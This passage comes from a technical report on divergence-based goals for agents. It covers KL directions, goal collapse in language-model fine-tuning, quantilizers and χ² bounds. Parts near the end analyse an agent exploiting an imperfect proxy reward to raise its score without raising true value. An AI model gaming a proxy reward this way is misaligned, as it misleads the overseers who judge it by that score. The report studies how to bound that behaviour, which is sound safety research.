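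Reverse KL suits the task because it evaluates the target only at poses the arm can produce. An unreachable component adds nothing to the loss, and the planner can choose another. Forward KL averages over the whole target, including poses the arm cannot reach. If a single bell curve models the hand's pose, forward KL would also average grasps on opposite sides of the box and pull the hand towards the space the box occupies.

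Conkey writes on his page about the paper that he did not get it published and that reviewers questioned what goal distributions offer beyond ordinary goal points. The arm test partly answers them, because using a target distribution removed the need for a separate check of whether each pose was reachable. A conventional planner could run that check and discard the unreachable poses, and the experiment didn't compare the two approaches on speed or success.

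In the remaining 3.6 per cent of cases, the solver got stuck on a plan that small changes couldn't improve. Conkey and Hermans had already chosen a solver that tries many random variations, because a gradient-based one depended too heavily on its initial guess. Running the planner from several starting points and keeping the plan with the lowest loss would probably avoid some of these failures, but it would take more computation.

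## Training towards the target and diagnosing collapse

The repair robot's designer could find the best policy by solving an equation. Most agents start from an initial behaviour and improve it in many small steps, each based on a limited number of trials. The information required at each step depends on the direction of KL divergence. Training in either direction can end in goal collapse, where the agent pursues only one of several outcomes that its designer wanted. Goal collapse has several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

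### What each direction needs

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a policy, and let q be the outcome distribution they produce. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to θ raises a quantity fastest, so training moves against the gradient of the divergence. For reverse KL,

∇KL(q‖p) = −E_q[(ln p(x) − ln q(x)) ∇ ln q(x)],

where E_q is an average over the agent's own outcomes. This is the formula for the policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning, with ln p(x) − ln q(x) in place of the reward. After each trial, training makes the outcome more likely if this implied reward is above average and less likely if it is below. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the designer needs to know the target only up to a constant factor. For a target built from utilities, exp(u/T) is enough, without Z.

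The forward KL gradient has two equivalent forms:

∇KL(p‖q) = −E_p[∇ ln q(x)] = −E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) ∇ ln q(x)].

In the first form, training draws outcomes from the target and makes each more likely, as in supervised learning from examples. In the second form, training uses the agent's own outcomes and multiplies each by an importance weight, p/q, to correct for the agent producing them at rates that differ from the target's. For the guard robot that divides its nights (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), the values are as follows.

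| Place | Target, p | Robot, q | Implied reward, ln(p/q) | Importance weight, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.470 | 0.625 |
| Warehouse | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.981 | 2.667 |
| Roof | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 2 |

The warehouse has the highest value in both columns. Its implied reward and weight fall as the robot goes there more often, and when q equals p, every implied reward is 0 and every weight is 1.

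The two directions differ more when an outcome is very rare. If the robot visits the roof one night in a million, a visit has an implied reward of 11.5 and an importance weight of 100,000. A batch of a thousand trial nights has about a one in a thousand chance of containing a visit, so nearly every batch has none, and the rare batch that has one produces a huge correction under forward KL. If the robot never visits the roof, the batches contain no information about it under either direction, even though forward KL is infinite.

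Drawing outcomes from the target avoids the problem, because one draw in ten is the roof. A language model can imitate a drawn sentence directly, since the sentence is also the sequence of actions that produces it. A robot that draws "roof" still needs to learn how to get there, either from a demonstration or from a model of its environment that predicts how changes to its policy affect its chance of reaching the roof. Conkey and Hermans's planner could use the forward direction because it could make such predictions.

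Reverse KL has its own difficulty because the implied reward contains the probability of an outcome, q(x), whereas a policy specifies the probabilities of actions. Training can replace ∇ ln q(x) with the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions the agent took, because the average is the same. The −ln q(x) inside the reward has no such substitute, so the designer has to estimate it, either by counting outcomes when there are only a few places or by fitting a separate density model, as Lee and colleagues did. Using action probabilities there would reward varied actions rather than varied outcomes.

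### Maximising a score

If the designer leaves out −ln q, the agent maximises only its average score. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley call the result "distribution collapse" and argue that neither bad exploration nor a bad reward causes it. They point out that even if a language model had tried every possible sentence, and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy would still be to produce the top-scoring sentence every time.

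When several outcomes tie for the top score, any division among them is equally good, so one might expect the agent to keep whatever variety it started with. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show why it may not. They consider a policy with one adjustable number per outcome, in which an outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, then for any outcomes i and j,

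d/dt ln(q_i/q_j) = q_i a_i − q_j a_j,

where t is training time and a, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the agent's current average. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability. Between two equally good outcomes that both beat the average, the more common one therefore grows faster, which makes it more common still.

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel in two ways, A and B. Either way earns a reward of 1, and a failed delivery earns 0. At first, the robot delivers by A on 30 per cent of trips and by B on 20 per cent, and fails on the rest. Solving the equation gives these odds as the robot improves.

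| Failure rate | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 12.8 to 1 |

The drift slows as failures disappear, because the advantages of A and B shrink towards zero, but the odds keep growing without limit.

Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm, but their equation supports a narrower claim. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the outcome probabilities don't change. Another training rule, the natural gradient, changes the log-odds between outcomes i and j by a_i − a_j, so equally rewarded outcomes keep their original odds relative to each other. An entropy bonus on outcomes also changes the objective by adding a reward that rises as an outcome becomes rarer.

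An entropy bonus on actions is much less reliable, as one of their experiments shows. An agent moved through a grid to one of two equally rewarded endpoints, A or B. There were 35 paths to A and 7 to B, so an agent choosing evenly among the paths would reach A 83 per cent of the time. They trained the agent using GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt with a group of other attempts at the same task, and added entropy regularisation. The agent found both endpoints early in training but ended up going to A almost every time.

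The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome within the group. Suppose A and B each have a reward of 1, and 12 of 16 attempts end at A and 4 at B. Each visit to A then earns 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each visit to B earns 1/0.25, or 4, so both outcomes receive the same total reward. In the idealised case, the agent's probability of reaching each outcome settles in proportion to that outcome's unscaled reward. With this change, the grid agent kept visiting A and B at similar rates, although it still used only a few of the paths to each.

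The method amounts to forward KL trained on the agent's own samples. If the rewards are rescaled to add up to 1, they form the target distribution p, and the scaled reward r/q is exactly the importance weight p/q. The method therefore also fails to correct outcomes missing from the group.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of problems for language models, each with a known, finite list of valid answers. They measured the share of valid answers that a trained model found, averaged over five runs, and compared the method with ordinary GRPO and with FlowRL, which is meant to match a distribution over outcomes.

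| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the method is sensitive to its settings. To avoid enormous rewards, it treats any frequency below a chosen floor as equal to the floor. On the causal task, recovery ranged from 17.6 to 43.9 per cent across the group sizes and floors tested, and the main result uses the best combination. Larger groups did not reliably help. With a floor of 0.2, recovery was 43.9 per cent for groups of 16, 25.6 per cent for groups of 32 and 42.2 per cent for groups of 64. The method also needs countable outcomes and rewards that arrive only at the end of a task, and it does not directly apply to algorithms that learn from a separate estimate of future reward.

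### Whether variety belongs in the reward

Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude more broadly that reward maximisation is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models. A KL penalty can be folded into the reward, but the new reward contains −ln q, so it changes whenever the policy does, unlike an ordinary reward. They also point to a method that gets comparable results by minimising forward KL, which isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. They credit the divergence for the good results, because minimising one works well even without maximising reward, and maximising reward without one leads to collapse.

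Critics reply that collapse onto the best output is often what one should want. An agent usually does best by taking the action that looks best on its evidence, with no randomness. Someone who wants ten different attempts at a problem can reward the tenth for succeeding where the first nine failed, which makes near-copies worthless. On this view, a designer who values variety should put it in the reward, and keeping the model close to its original distribution is a crude substitute. This argument is stronger for an agent that acts over many steps than for a model that writes one passage of text.

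The paper concedes part of this in a footnote. In translation or summarisation, a user may care only about the single best output, though a full distribution still helps to measure the model's uncertainty and can lead to a better final choice. A separate reason to stay near the original distribution is that the reward may be wrong, but the heavy-tail results show that a KL penalty gives limited protection.

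For a goal over outcomes, the dispute is mostly about what the target means. The critics are right about the robot with one chance to catch a burglar. For the patrol robot, the designer could follow their advice by rewarding each visit according to how long the place has gone unguarded. That would work, but the designer would have to find rewards that produce a 50:40:10 split instead of specifying the split directly as a target distribution.

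### A target that is already peaked

An agent can also look collapsed because it has matched its target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this is common when a language model maximises reward with a KL penalty. The paper first appeared in October 2025 under a slightly shorter title. With a reward R and a reverse KL penalty of weight β towards a reference policy p₀, the agent's optimum is again the implied target

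p(x) = p₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z.

Z cancels when we compare two outcomes, which leaves

ln [p(x₁)/p(x₂)] = ln [p₀(x₁)/p₀(x₂)] + [R(x₁) − R(x₂)]/β.

Suppose the reference gives two outcomes the same probability, one scores 0.01 more than the other, and β is 0.001, a commonly used value. A perfectly trained agent then produces the higher-scoring outcome e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as often as the other. With a gap of 0.1, the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The agent will almost never produce the lower-scoring outcome, even though the designer may regard the two as equally good and the reward may not be accurate to within 0.01.

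*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that such an agent cannot collapse. The proof relies on the fact that the optimum gives every action some probability if the reference does. But an action with a probability of one in 22,000 adds almost no variety in practice.

When two outcomes have equal rewards, the last term of the ratio formula vanishes and they keep the odds they had under the reference. This is usual when a program checks answers and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference, it is also 15 times as likely under the optimum, whatever the value of β. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change the odds between correct ones.

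When outcomes differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the agent prefers. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 possible outcomes and two high-reward peaks. The familiar peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and the unfamiliar peak a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The target gives the two peaks equal probability when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The trained agent preferred the familiar peak at β = 0.15 and the unfamiliar one at β = 0.10. In such a case, a designer who wants both peaks has to set β almost exactly right.

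Raising β softens large differences in reward but also keeps more low-reward outcomes. Adding an entropy bonus with weight η changes the optimum to one proportional to

p₀(x)^(β/(β+η)) exp(R(x)/(β + η)).

When η equals β, the 15 to 1 imbalance falls to about 3.9 to 1. But the bonus flattens the whole reference distribution, so any nonsense that the reference made unlikely also becomes more likely.

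### Forward KL as a penalty

Replacing the penalty with β KL(p₀‖q) seems like an obvious remedy, given the reputation of forward KL for covering everything. But this objective is not a forward KL fit to a target. A forward KL fit draws samples from a fixed target and makes them more likely. Here, only the penalty averages over a fixed distribution, the reference, while the reward still averages over whatever the agent does. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that no target chosen independently of the policy gives the same gradient, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward. When some of the highest-reward outcomes lie within the reference's support, the optimum is

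q(x) = β p₀(x) / (Λ − R(x)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose again that the reference gives two outcomes a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0.99, and β is 0.001. With the forward penalty, the optimum gives them about 95 and 5 per cent. These odds of 20 to 1 are still lopsided, but far less extreme than the 22,000 to 1 under the reverse penalty. When the rewards are equal, both penalties preserve the reference's odds.

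The forward penalty may not keep an agent away from outcomes that the reference never produces, which is forward KL's usual weakness as a safety limit. If such an outcome has the highest reward, the optimum can give it a positive probability.

### Raising the reward of neglected outcomes

Since the target causes this kind of collapse, GX-Chen and colleagues change the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold τ for what counts as a good outcome. Among the good outcomes in a batch, it picks as its anchor, z, the one that the reference finds most probable. It leaves rewards below the threshold alone and replaces the reward of every good outcome x with

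R(z) + β[ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(x)].

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels p₀(x), so every good outcome ends up with the same probability. In the 15 to 1 example with β = 0.001, the neglected answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.0027. This small correction is enough because the target is very sensitive to reward.

MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold, so the designer must choose it carefully. It also equalises the probability of individual outputs rather than kinds of output. If there are a thousand ways to write one solution and only one way to write another, the first gets nearly all the probability. And because MARA adjusts only the outputs in the current batch, it cannot find a solution that the agent never tries.

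In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to produce either 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both answers equally. With the usual penalty, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two answers almost equally often, and the model was correct as often as before.

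A peaked target does not explain all of this. With equal rewards, the target keeps the original model's odds between 1 and 2. A run that settles on 2 has therefore moved away from its target. So has a run that settles entirely on 1, unless the original model almost never chose 2. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, or chance in small batches, probably contributed.

The second test used open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model against one reward model, then scored it with a different reward model and compared ten answers to each question. GRPO and RLOO are the ordinary training methods. One version of MARA uses a reverse KL penalty and the other uses a forward one.

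| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct ideas in ten answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The scores improved more clearly than the variety did. The standard error for distinct ideas is about 0.25, so the reverse version's advantage over GRPO could easily be due to chance. MARA did no better than ordinary training on semantic diversity, which compares the meanings of whole answers, and the untrained model scored highest on that measure.

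The third test was to design drug-like molecules using at most 10,000 reward evaluations. On one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct molecules above a reward of 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, the algorithm it modified. Above 0.85, the averages were 1,796 and 1,614, with standard deviations of 210 and 407 over five runs. The gains on a second task were similarly modest. When the researchers doubled one of the algorithm's settings, REINVENT found more molecules in three of the four comparisons. The evidence for MARA is therefore good in the two-answer test, where the target is easy to analyse, but weaker in the realistic tasks.

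### Changing the divergence

Other researchers blame the choice of divergence instead. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) defines an explicit target by removing every incorrect answer from a model's original distribution and keeping the relative probabilities of the correct ones. This target can be as varied as the original model. The paper attributes the loss of variety to minimising reverse KL within the limited family of distributions that a neural network can represent. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) likewise argues that researchers have neglected other f-divergences as a way to prevent collapse.

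Kruszewski and colleagues train with α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. The implied reward is

[(p(x)/q(x))^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α).

When the model produces a correct answer a hundred times too rarely, this reward is 99 at α = 0, 18 at α = 0.5 and 4.6 as α approaches 1. Low values of α therefore boost such answers much more, but they also make training noisier. Kruszewski and colleagues control the noise by dropping the constant divisor and capping the reward at 10. They found that training without a cap was unstable when α was about 0.5 or lower.

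They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The training set had about 10,000 solvable problems, with 200 more held back for testing. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 attempted proofs. They measured how often a single attempt succeeded, which they call precision, and how often at least one of 256 attempts did, which they call coverage.

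No setting of α was best on both precision and coverage. At α = 0.25, the model had the highest coverage of any method tested and was still considerably more precise than the original model. At α = 0.995 and above, it matched the precision of ordinary reinforcement learning, usually with better coverage. The GRPO-trained model did much better than the original model on a single attempt, but the original model did better with 16 attempts per problem. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model produced 16 identical proofs.

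Many problems of medium difficulty became easy for both the GRPO model and the model trained at α = 0.999, but these models lost coverage because they stopped solving many problems that the original model had solved occasionally. At α = 0.25, fewer problems became easier, but only three became unsolvable within the 256 attempts.

These experiments do not isolate the direction of KL, because the GRPO baseline had no KL penalty. It maximised its score with no entropy term, so we would already expect it to lose variety, given the arguments about score maximisation. A version of GRPO with a strong reverse KL penalty kept most of its coverage. The setting α = 0.999 is also close to plain score maximisation. Before the subtraction and the cap, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct answer at the right frequency gets 1, and a correct answer that the model produces a hundred times too rarely gets 100^0.001,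 or about 1.005. The model therefore has almost no extra incentive to recover rare proofs.

Kruszewski and colleagues say they don't know whether low values of α help by changing the best distribution the network can reach or the path training takes. They suggest starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path would matter. If it didn't, the limits of the network would be the more likely explanation. The experiments also cover only one model and one kind of task.

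### Finding the cause

For a designer facing a collapsed agent, the four possible causes call for different checks.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The objective has no entropy term | The average score rises while the variety of outcomes keeps falling, even if the agent starts at the target | Include −ln q over outcomes, or use inverse probability scaling |
| The target is already peaked | The agent's outcome frequencies agree with the target's | Rewrite the target, raise T or β, or adjust rewards as MARA does |
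| A restricted policy is stuck at a local optimum | With plenty of samples, different starting points lead to different peaks | Try several starting points, or let the policy draw a goal at random before it acts |
| Training has too few relevant samples | Some of the target's outcomes never appear in a batch, and demonstrations or larger batches change the result | Draw examples from the target, demonstrate the missing outcomes, or start from a more varied policy |

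The designer can check for a peaked target before training by calculating the odds between outcomes that ought to be comparable. For a target built from rewards, the ratio formula gives these odds directly. If two outcomes the designer considers equally good have odds of 22,000 to 1, the target itself will cause the collapse, and a better optimiser will only match that target more closely.

A low divergence doesn't show that the agent has kept every goal. Suppose the guard robot never visits the roof and splits its nights between the gate and the warehouse in the right proportions, 5 to 4. Its reverse KL is only 0.105. The implied rewards of the gate and the warehouse are also equal, at −0.105 each, so the robot's own samples give it no reason to change. A designer who knows the target only up to a constant cannot even tell that the divergence is above zero. The designer can detect the missing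 roof only by comparing the outcomes in the target with those the robot has produced.

Where possible, starting the agent at the target lets the designer tell a faulty objective from a failure to reach the target. Suppose a guard robot already divides its nights between the gate, warehouse and roof in the target proportions (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Under reverse KL, the implied reward is then zero everywhere, so training does not change the robot's behaviour on average. If the designer has left out the entropy term, the rewards are ln p, or −0.693 for the gate, −0.916 for the warehouse and −2.303 for the roof. Only the roof is below the average of −0.943, so training first moves the robot off the roof and eventually sends it to the gate every night. If the robot stays at the target when it starts there but collapses from its usual starting point, the objective is sound and the problem is the samples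 or a local optimum. Small batches can make the robot stop visiting the roof by chance even under the right objective, so the designer should repeat the test with larger batches before concluding that the objective is wrong.

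## Comparing other f-divergences

Forward and reverse KL are both f-divergences, which are built from the ratio q/p at each outcome. The designer may want an f-divergence that rules out outcomes with zero probability under the target without requiring the agent to produce every outcome with positive probability, or one that stays finite whatever the agent does. Two numbers determine how an f-divergence treats outcomes that have zero probability under only one of the two distributions.

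### Two limits

An f-divergence starts from a function f with f(1) = 0 whose curve is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The divergence is

D_f = Σ p(x) f(q(x)/p(x)).

Setting f(t) = t ln t gives reverse KL, and f(t) = −ln t gives forward KL. Because f is convex, the total is never negative.

If the agent never produces outcome x, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is 0 and the term is p(x) f(0). So f(0) is the penalty for each unit of target probability that the agent omits. If we write t for this ratio, the term equals q(x) f(t)/t. As p(x) shrinks to zero, t goes to infinity, and the term approaches q(x) times the limit of f(t)/t. This limit is the penalty for each unit of probability that the agent puts on outcomes that have zero probability under the target.

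Published values of these limits can differ. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, give the second limit for forward KL as 0, while Kruszewski and colleagues give it as 1. Both are correct. Because p and q both sum to 1, adding c(t − 1) to f raises the second limit by c and lowers f(0) by c without changing the divergence. The table below uses the version of f that is flat at t = 1, which makes every term zero or positive.

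| Divergence | f(t) | f(0): target outcome omitted | Limit of f(t)/t: forbidden outcome caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | t ln t − t + 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Forward KL | −ln t + t − 1 | infinite | 1 |
| Jeffreys (sum of the two) | (t − 1) ln t | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | half the distance from t to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[t ln t − (1 + t) ln((1 + t)/2)] | 0.35 | 0.35 |
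| Squared Hellinger | ½(√t − 1)² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| χ²(q‖p) | (t − 1)² | 1 | infinite |
| χ²(p‖q) | (t − 1)²/t | infinite | 1 |
| α-divergence, α between 0 and 1 | (t^α − αt − 1 + α)/(α(α − 1)) | 1/α | 1/(1 − α) |

Some of these entries depend on how the divergence is scaled. Go and colleagues define Jensen–Shannon without the factor of a half, so their values are twice as large. Doubling a divergence doesn't change which policy minimises it. The most important property is whether each limit is finite, and doubling doesn't change that either.

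For α-divergences, the second limit is infinite when α is 1 or more, so the agent must avoid forbidden outcomes entirely. When α is 0 or less, f(0) is infinite, so the agent must cover the whole target. When α is between 0 and 1, both limits are finite, so neither requirement applies. No single value of α imposes both requirements, but the Jeffreys divergence does so by adding two members of the family.

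### Divergences without a veto

Suppose again that the guard robot's target gives fires a probability of zero, and the robot starts a fire on a share δ of its nights but otherwise matches the target. Total variation is then exactly δ, half from the fires and half from the nights lost from other places. Jensen–Shannon is about 0.35δ and squared Hellinger about 0.5δ. These penalties are small, even compared with those for other faults. A useful comparison is the safe but clumsy robot that divides its nights (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) instead of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

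| Divergence | Fires on 1% of nights | Safe but clumsy | Fire rate at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | infinite | 0.194 | none |
| χ²(q‖p) | infinite | 0.361 | none |
| Jeffreys | infinite | 0.421 | none |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.005 | 0.052 | 10% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.003 | 0.051 | 14% |
| Forward KL | 0.010 | 0.227 | 20% |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.300 | 30% |
| χ²(p‖q) | 0.010 | 0.579 | 37% |

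The last column doesn't depend on scale. A designer who minimises total variation would choose the robot that starts fires over the clumsy one as long as it started them on fewer than 30 per cent of nights. With Jensen–Shannon, which has a reputation as a sensible compromise between the KL directions, that threshold is 14 per cent. Raising α towards 1 lowers the threshold gradually, to 2 per cent at α = 0.9 and about 0.2 per cent at α = 0.99.

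A bounded divergence can still be useful when the target is faulty in both ways at once. If the robot can't reach the roof and every policy carries some risk of an injury to which the target gives zero probability, both KL directions are infinite for every policy. Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger can still rank the policies. Total variation is also simple to interpret, since it is the largest difference between the probabilities that q and p give to any set of outcomes. If it is 0.01, no accident can be more than one percentage point more likely than it is under the target. This guarantee is helpful for common mishaps but too loose to be useful for disasters that should happen once in a million nights.

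Minimising the Jeffreys divergence rules out any outcome with zero target probability, but it also requires the agent to give some probability to every outcome the target includes. If the designer accidentally gives fires a probability of 0.001, a robot that never starts one has an infinite divergence, as it does under forward KL. When both KL directions are finite, minimising Jeffreys leads to a compromise between them. The repair robot from the earlier example has a target of (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) for completing A, completing B and failing. Under Jeffreys it attempts job A on 61 per cent of days, compared with 49 per cent under forward KL and 74 per cent under reverse KL.

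### Capping the ratio

The designer can also limit the ratio directly, by requiring q(x) ≤ C·p(x) for every outcome, for some C above 1. If C is 10, an outcome with a target probability of one in a million can happen at most once in 100,000 times, and an outcome with a target probability of zero can't happen at all. The agent may drop any outcome, as long as the others can take on its probability without exceeding their own limits. This rule is an extreme f-divergence, with f(t) equal to 0 up to t = C and infinite beyond it.

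Any agent that obeys a cap of 10 also has a reverse KL of at most ln 10, a χ²(q‖p) of at most 9 and a total variation of at most 0.9. But an agent can meet all three of these bounds and still far exceed the cap on rare outcomes.

| Limit on the agent | Highest rate for a one-in-a-million outcome |
|---|---|
| q ≤ 10p | 0.001% |
| χ²(q‖p) ≤ 9 | 0.3% |
| Reverse KL ≤ 2.303 | 20% |
| Total variation ≤ 0.9 | 90% |

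The cap also limits average harm. Multiplying both sides of q(x) ≤ C·p(x) by any non-negative loss and summing over outcomes shows that the agent's average loss is at most C times the target's. The designer doesn't need to know what the loss is. The cap removes the heavy-tail problem that Kwa and colleagues found for reverse KL, as long as the target's average loss is finite. In the example where rewards exceed t with probability 1/t², an agent could get an average reward of 202 with a negligible KL divergence, but a cap of 10 limits its average to at most 20.

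The best-known agent of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper presented in 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes it as picking a random action from the top n per cent of some base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might record how likely a person is to take each action. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent chooses each action at most ten times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

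Quantilizing also maximises average utility under the cap q ≤ C·p. To reach that maximum, the agent raises the probability of the best outcome to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. It then samples only from the top 1/C of the target. For example, the guard robot scores 5, 4 and 1 for guarding the gate, warehouse and roof, and its target is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). With a cap of C = 1.25, it guards the gate on 62.5 per cent of nights and the warehouse on the rest. Its average score is 4.625, compared with 4.2 for matching the target and 5 for guarding only the gate.

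Taylor's base distribution covers actions, whereas a target covers outcomes. If the environment responds to each action in the same way whoever takes it, a cap on actions gives the same cap on outcomes. Repetition is a bigger problem because the cap compounds. If the cap of 10 applies afresh each day, an agent can make an action with a base probability of 0.1 certain on each of six days, though the whole sequence had a probability of one in a million under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The designer can avoid this by treating the entire period of operation as one outcome and capping that.

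The main drawback is that the agent's success rate can't be much higher than the target's. If the target gives a useful invention a probability of one in 10,000, an agent with a cap of 10 can produce it at most one time in a thousand. Raising the cap to 1,000 would allow a success rate of 10 per cent, but it would also let a one-in-a-million disaster happen one time in a thousand. A cap therefore suits a target in which good outcomes are already fairly common. If their probability is 0.1, a cap of 10 allows the agent to succeed every time.

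A cap can also be impossible to satisfy. The repair robot fails on at least 10 per cent of days and its target allows 2 per cent, so no policy satisfies a cap below 5. With a cap of exactly 5, it has to attempt A every day. With a cap of 10, it must keep failures to 20 per cent, which means attempting A on at least 75 per cent of days, and minimising forward KL within the cap makes it attempt A on exactly 75 per cent. Combining the cap with forward KL keeps job B in the plan while limiting the failures that minimising forward KL alone would allow. If every policy sometimes produces an outcome with a target probability of zero, no value of C works.

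The guarantee from a cap also depends on the target being right. If an imitator wrongly gives an accident a probability of 0.001, an agent with a cap of 10 can cause it on one occasion in a hundred without exceeding the cap. Ordinary trials can't easily confirm that an agent obeys the cap, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that an outcome happens less than once in 100,000 nights takes about 300,000 nights without an occurrence.

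### What χ² bounds

The divergence χ²(q‖p) lies between reverse KL and the cap. It equals Σ q(x)²/p(x) − 1, so it is large when the agent often does something that is rare under the target. A robot that starts fires on 1 per cent of nights against a target of one in a million has a χ² of about 100, but its reverse KL is only 0.082.

Its most useful property concerns averages. For any quantity g that depends on the outcome,

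|E_q[g] − E_p[g]| ≤ σ(g) √χ²,

where σ(g) is the standard deviation of g under the target. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If a loss varies little under the target, an agent with a small χ² can't make its average much worse.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related result about agents that maximise an imperfect reward while staying near a reference policy. Suppose a designer can measure only a proxy score S, which has a correlation of r with the true value V when outcomes come from the reference p. Rescale both so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under p. We can then write

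S = rV + √(1 − r²) N,

where N is the part of the score unrelated to V, with the same mean and standard deviation. An agent can raise S by raising N, which is worthless. But its average of N is at most √χ², so for a positive r,

E_q[V] ≥ (E_q[S] − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

With a correlation of 0.8, an agent that raises the average score by 0.9 at a χ² of 1 must raise the true value by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. If it needs a χ² of 4 for the same gain in score, the bound falls to −0.375 and no longer guarantees any improvement. A designer can therefore judge a gain in score by how far the agent moved from p to get it.

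The guarantee doesn't cover some of the outcomes a designer would most want to prevent. It gives no bound if the loss has an infinite standard deviation under the target, as in the 1/t² example. Even if the standard deviation is finite, an estimate from samples may be badly wrong. Suppose a disaster has a target probability of one in 100 million and does 10,000 times as much damage as a standard deviation of ordinary outcomes. A sample of a million outcomes would have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The designer might then measure a correlation of 0.99 between score and value when the true figure is 0.70. An agent with a χ² of 9 could cause the disaster about three times in 10,000, for an average loss of three ordinary standard deviations.

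Reverse KL is never larger than χ²(q‖p), and *f-Policy Gradients* argues from a similar inequality that minimising χ² also minimises reverse KL. That follows only if the agent can match the target distribution. Otherwise, the policy with the lowest χ² may not have the lowest reverse KL. For example, if the target gives fires a probability of one in a million, the clumsy robot has a much lower χ² than the robot that starts fires, but a higher reverse KL.

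### Which divergences help an agent reach a goal

In *f-Policy Gradients*, Agarwal and colleagues trained agents to reach goals in mazes by minimising several f-divergences between the distribution of states an agent visits and the goal distribution. The paper's "FKL" is KL(agent‖goal), which is reverse KL in this report's terms.

For a goal at a single point g, the divergence simplifies to

D_f = f(q(g)) + L(1 − q(g)),

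where q(g) is the share of time the agent spends at the goal and L is the limit of f(t)/t. Whenever L is finite, this falls as q(g) rises. Forward KL, total variation, Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger therefore all have the same best policy, which is to spend as much time as possible at the goal. Reverse KL and χ²(q‖p) are infinite for any agent that starts somewhere else, because the target forbids every state on the way. To use them, the designer has to spread the goal out, for example into a bell curve.

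Theory seems to favour the divergences with a finite limit, but in the experiments reverse KL had the highest success rates across three mazes, followed by χ²(q‖p). The paper suggests that large mazes require a lot of exploration, which both divergences encourage by spreading out the agent's visits.

Another possible explanation is the size of the training signal. As with the two KL directions, the agent is in effect rewarded by −f′(q/p), where f′ is the slope of f. Suppose the agent spends a tenth of its time in each of two places far from the goal. The target gives the nearer place a probability of one in a million and the farther one a probability of one in a billion.

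| Divergence | Implied reward, nearer place | Implied reward, farther place |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −11.5 | −18.4 |
| χ²(q‖p) | −200,000 | −200,000,000 |
| Forward KL | −0.99999 | −1.00000 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | −0.5 |

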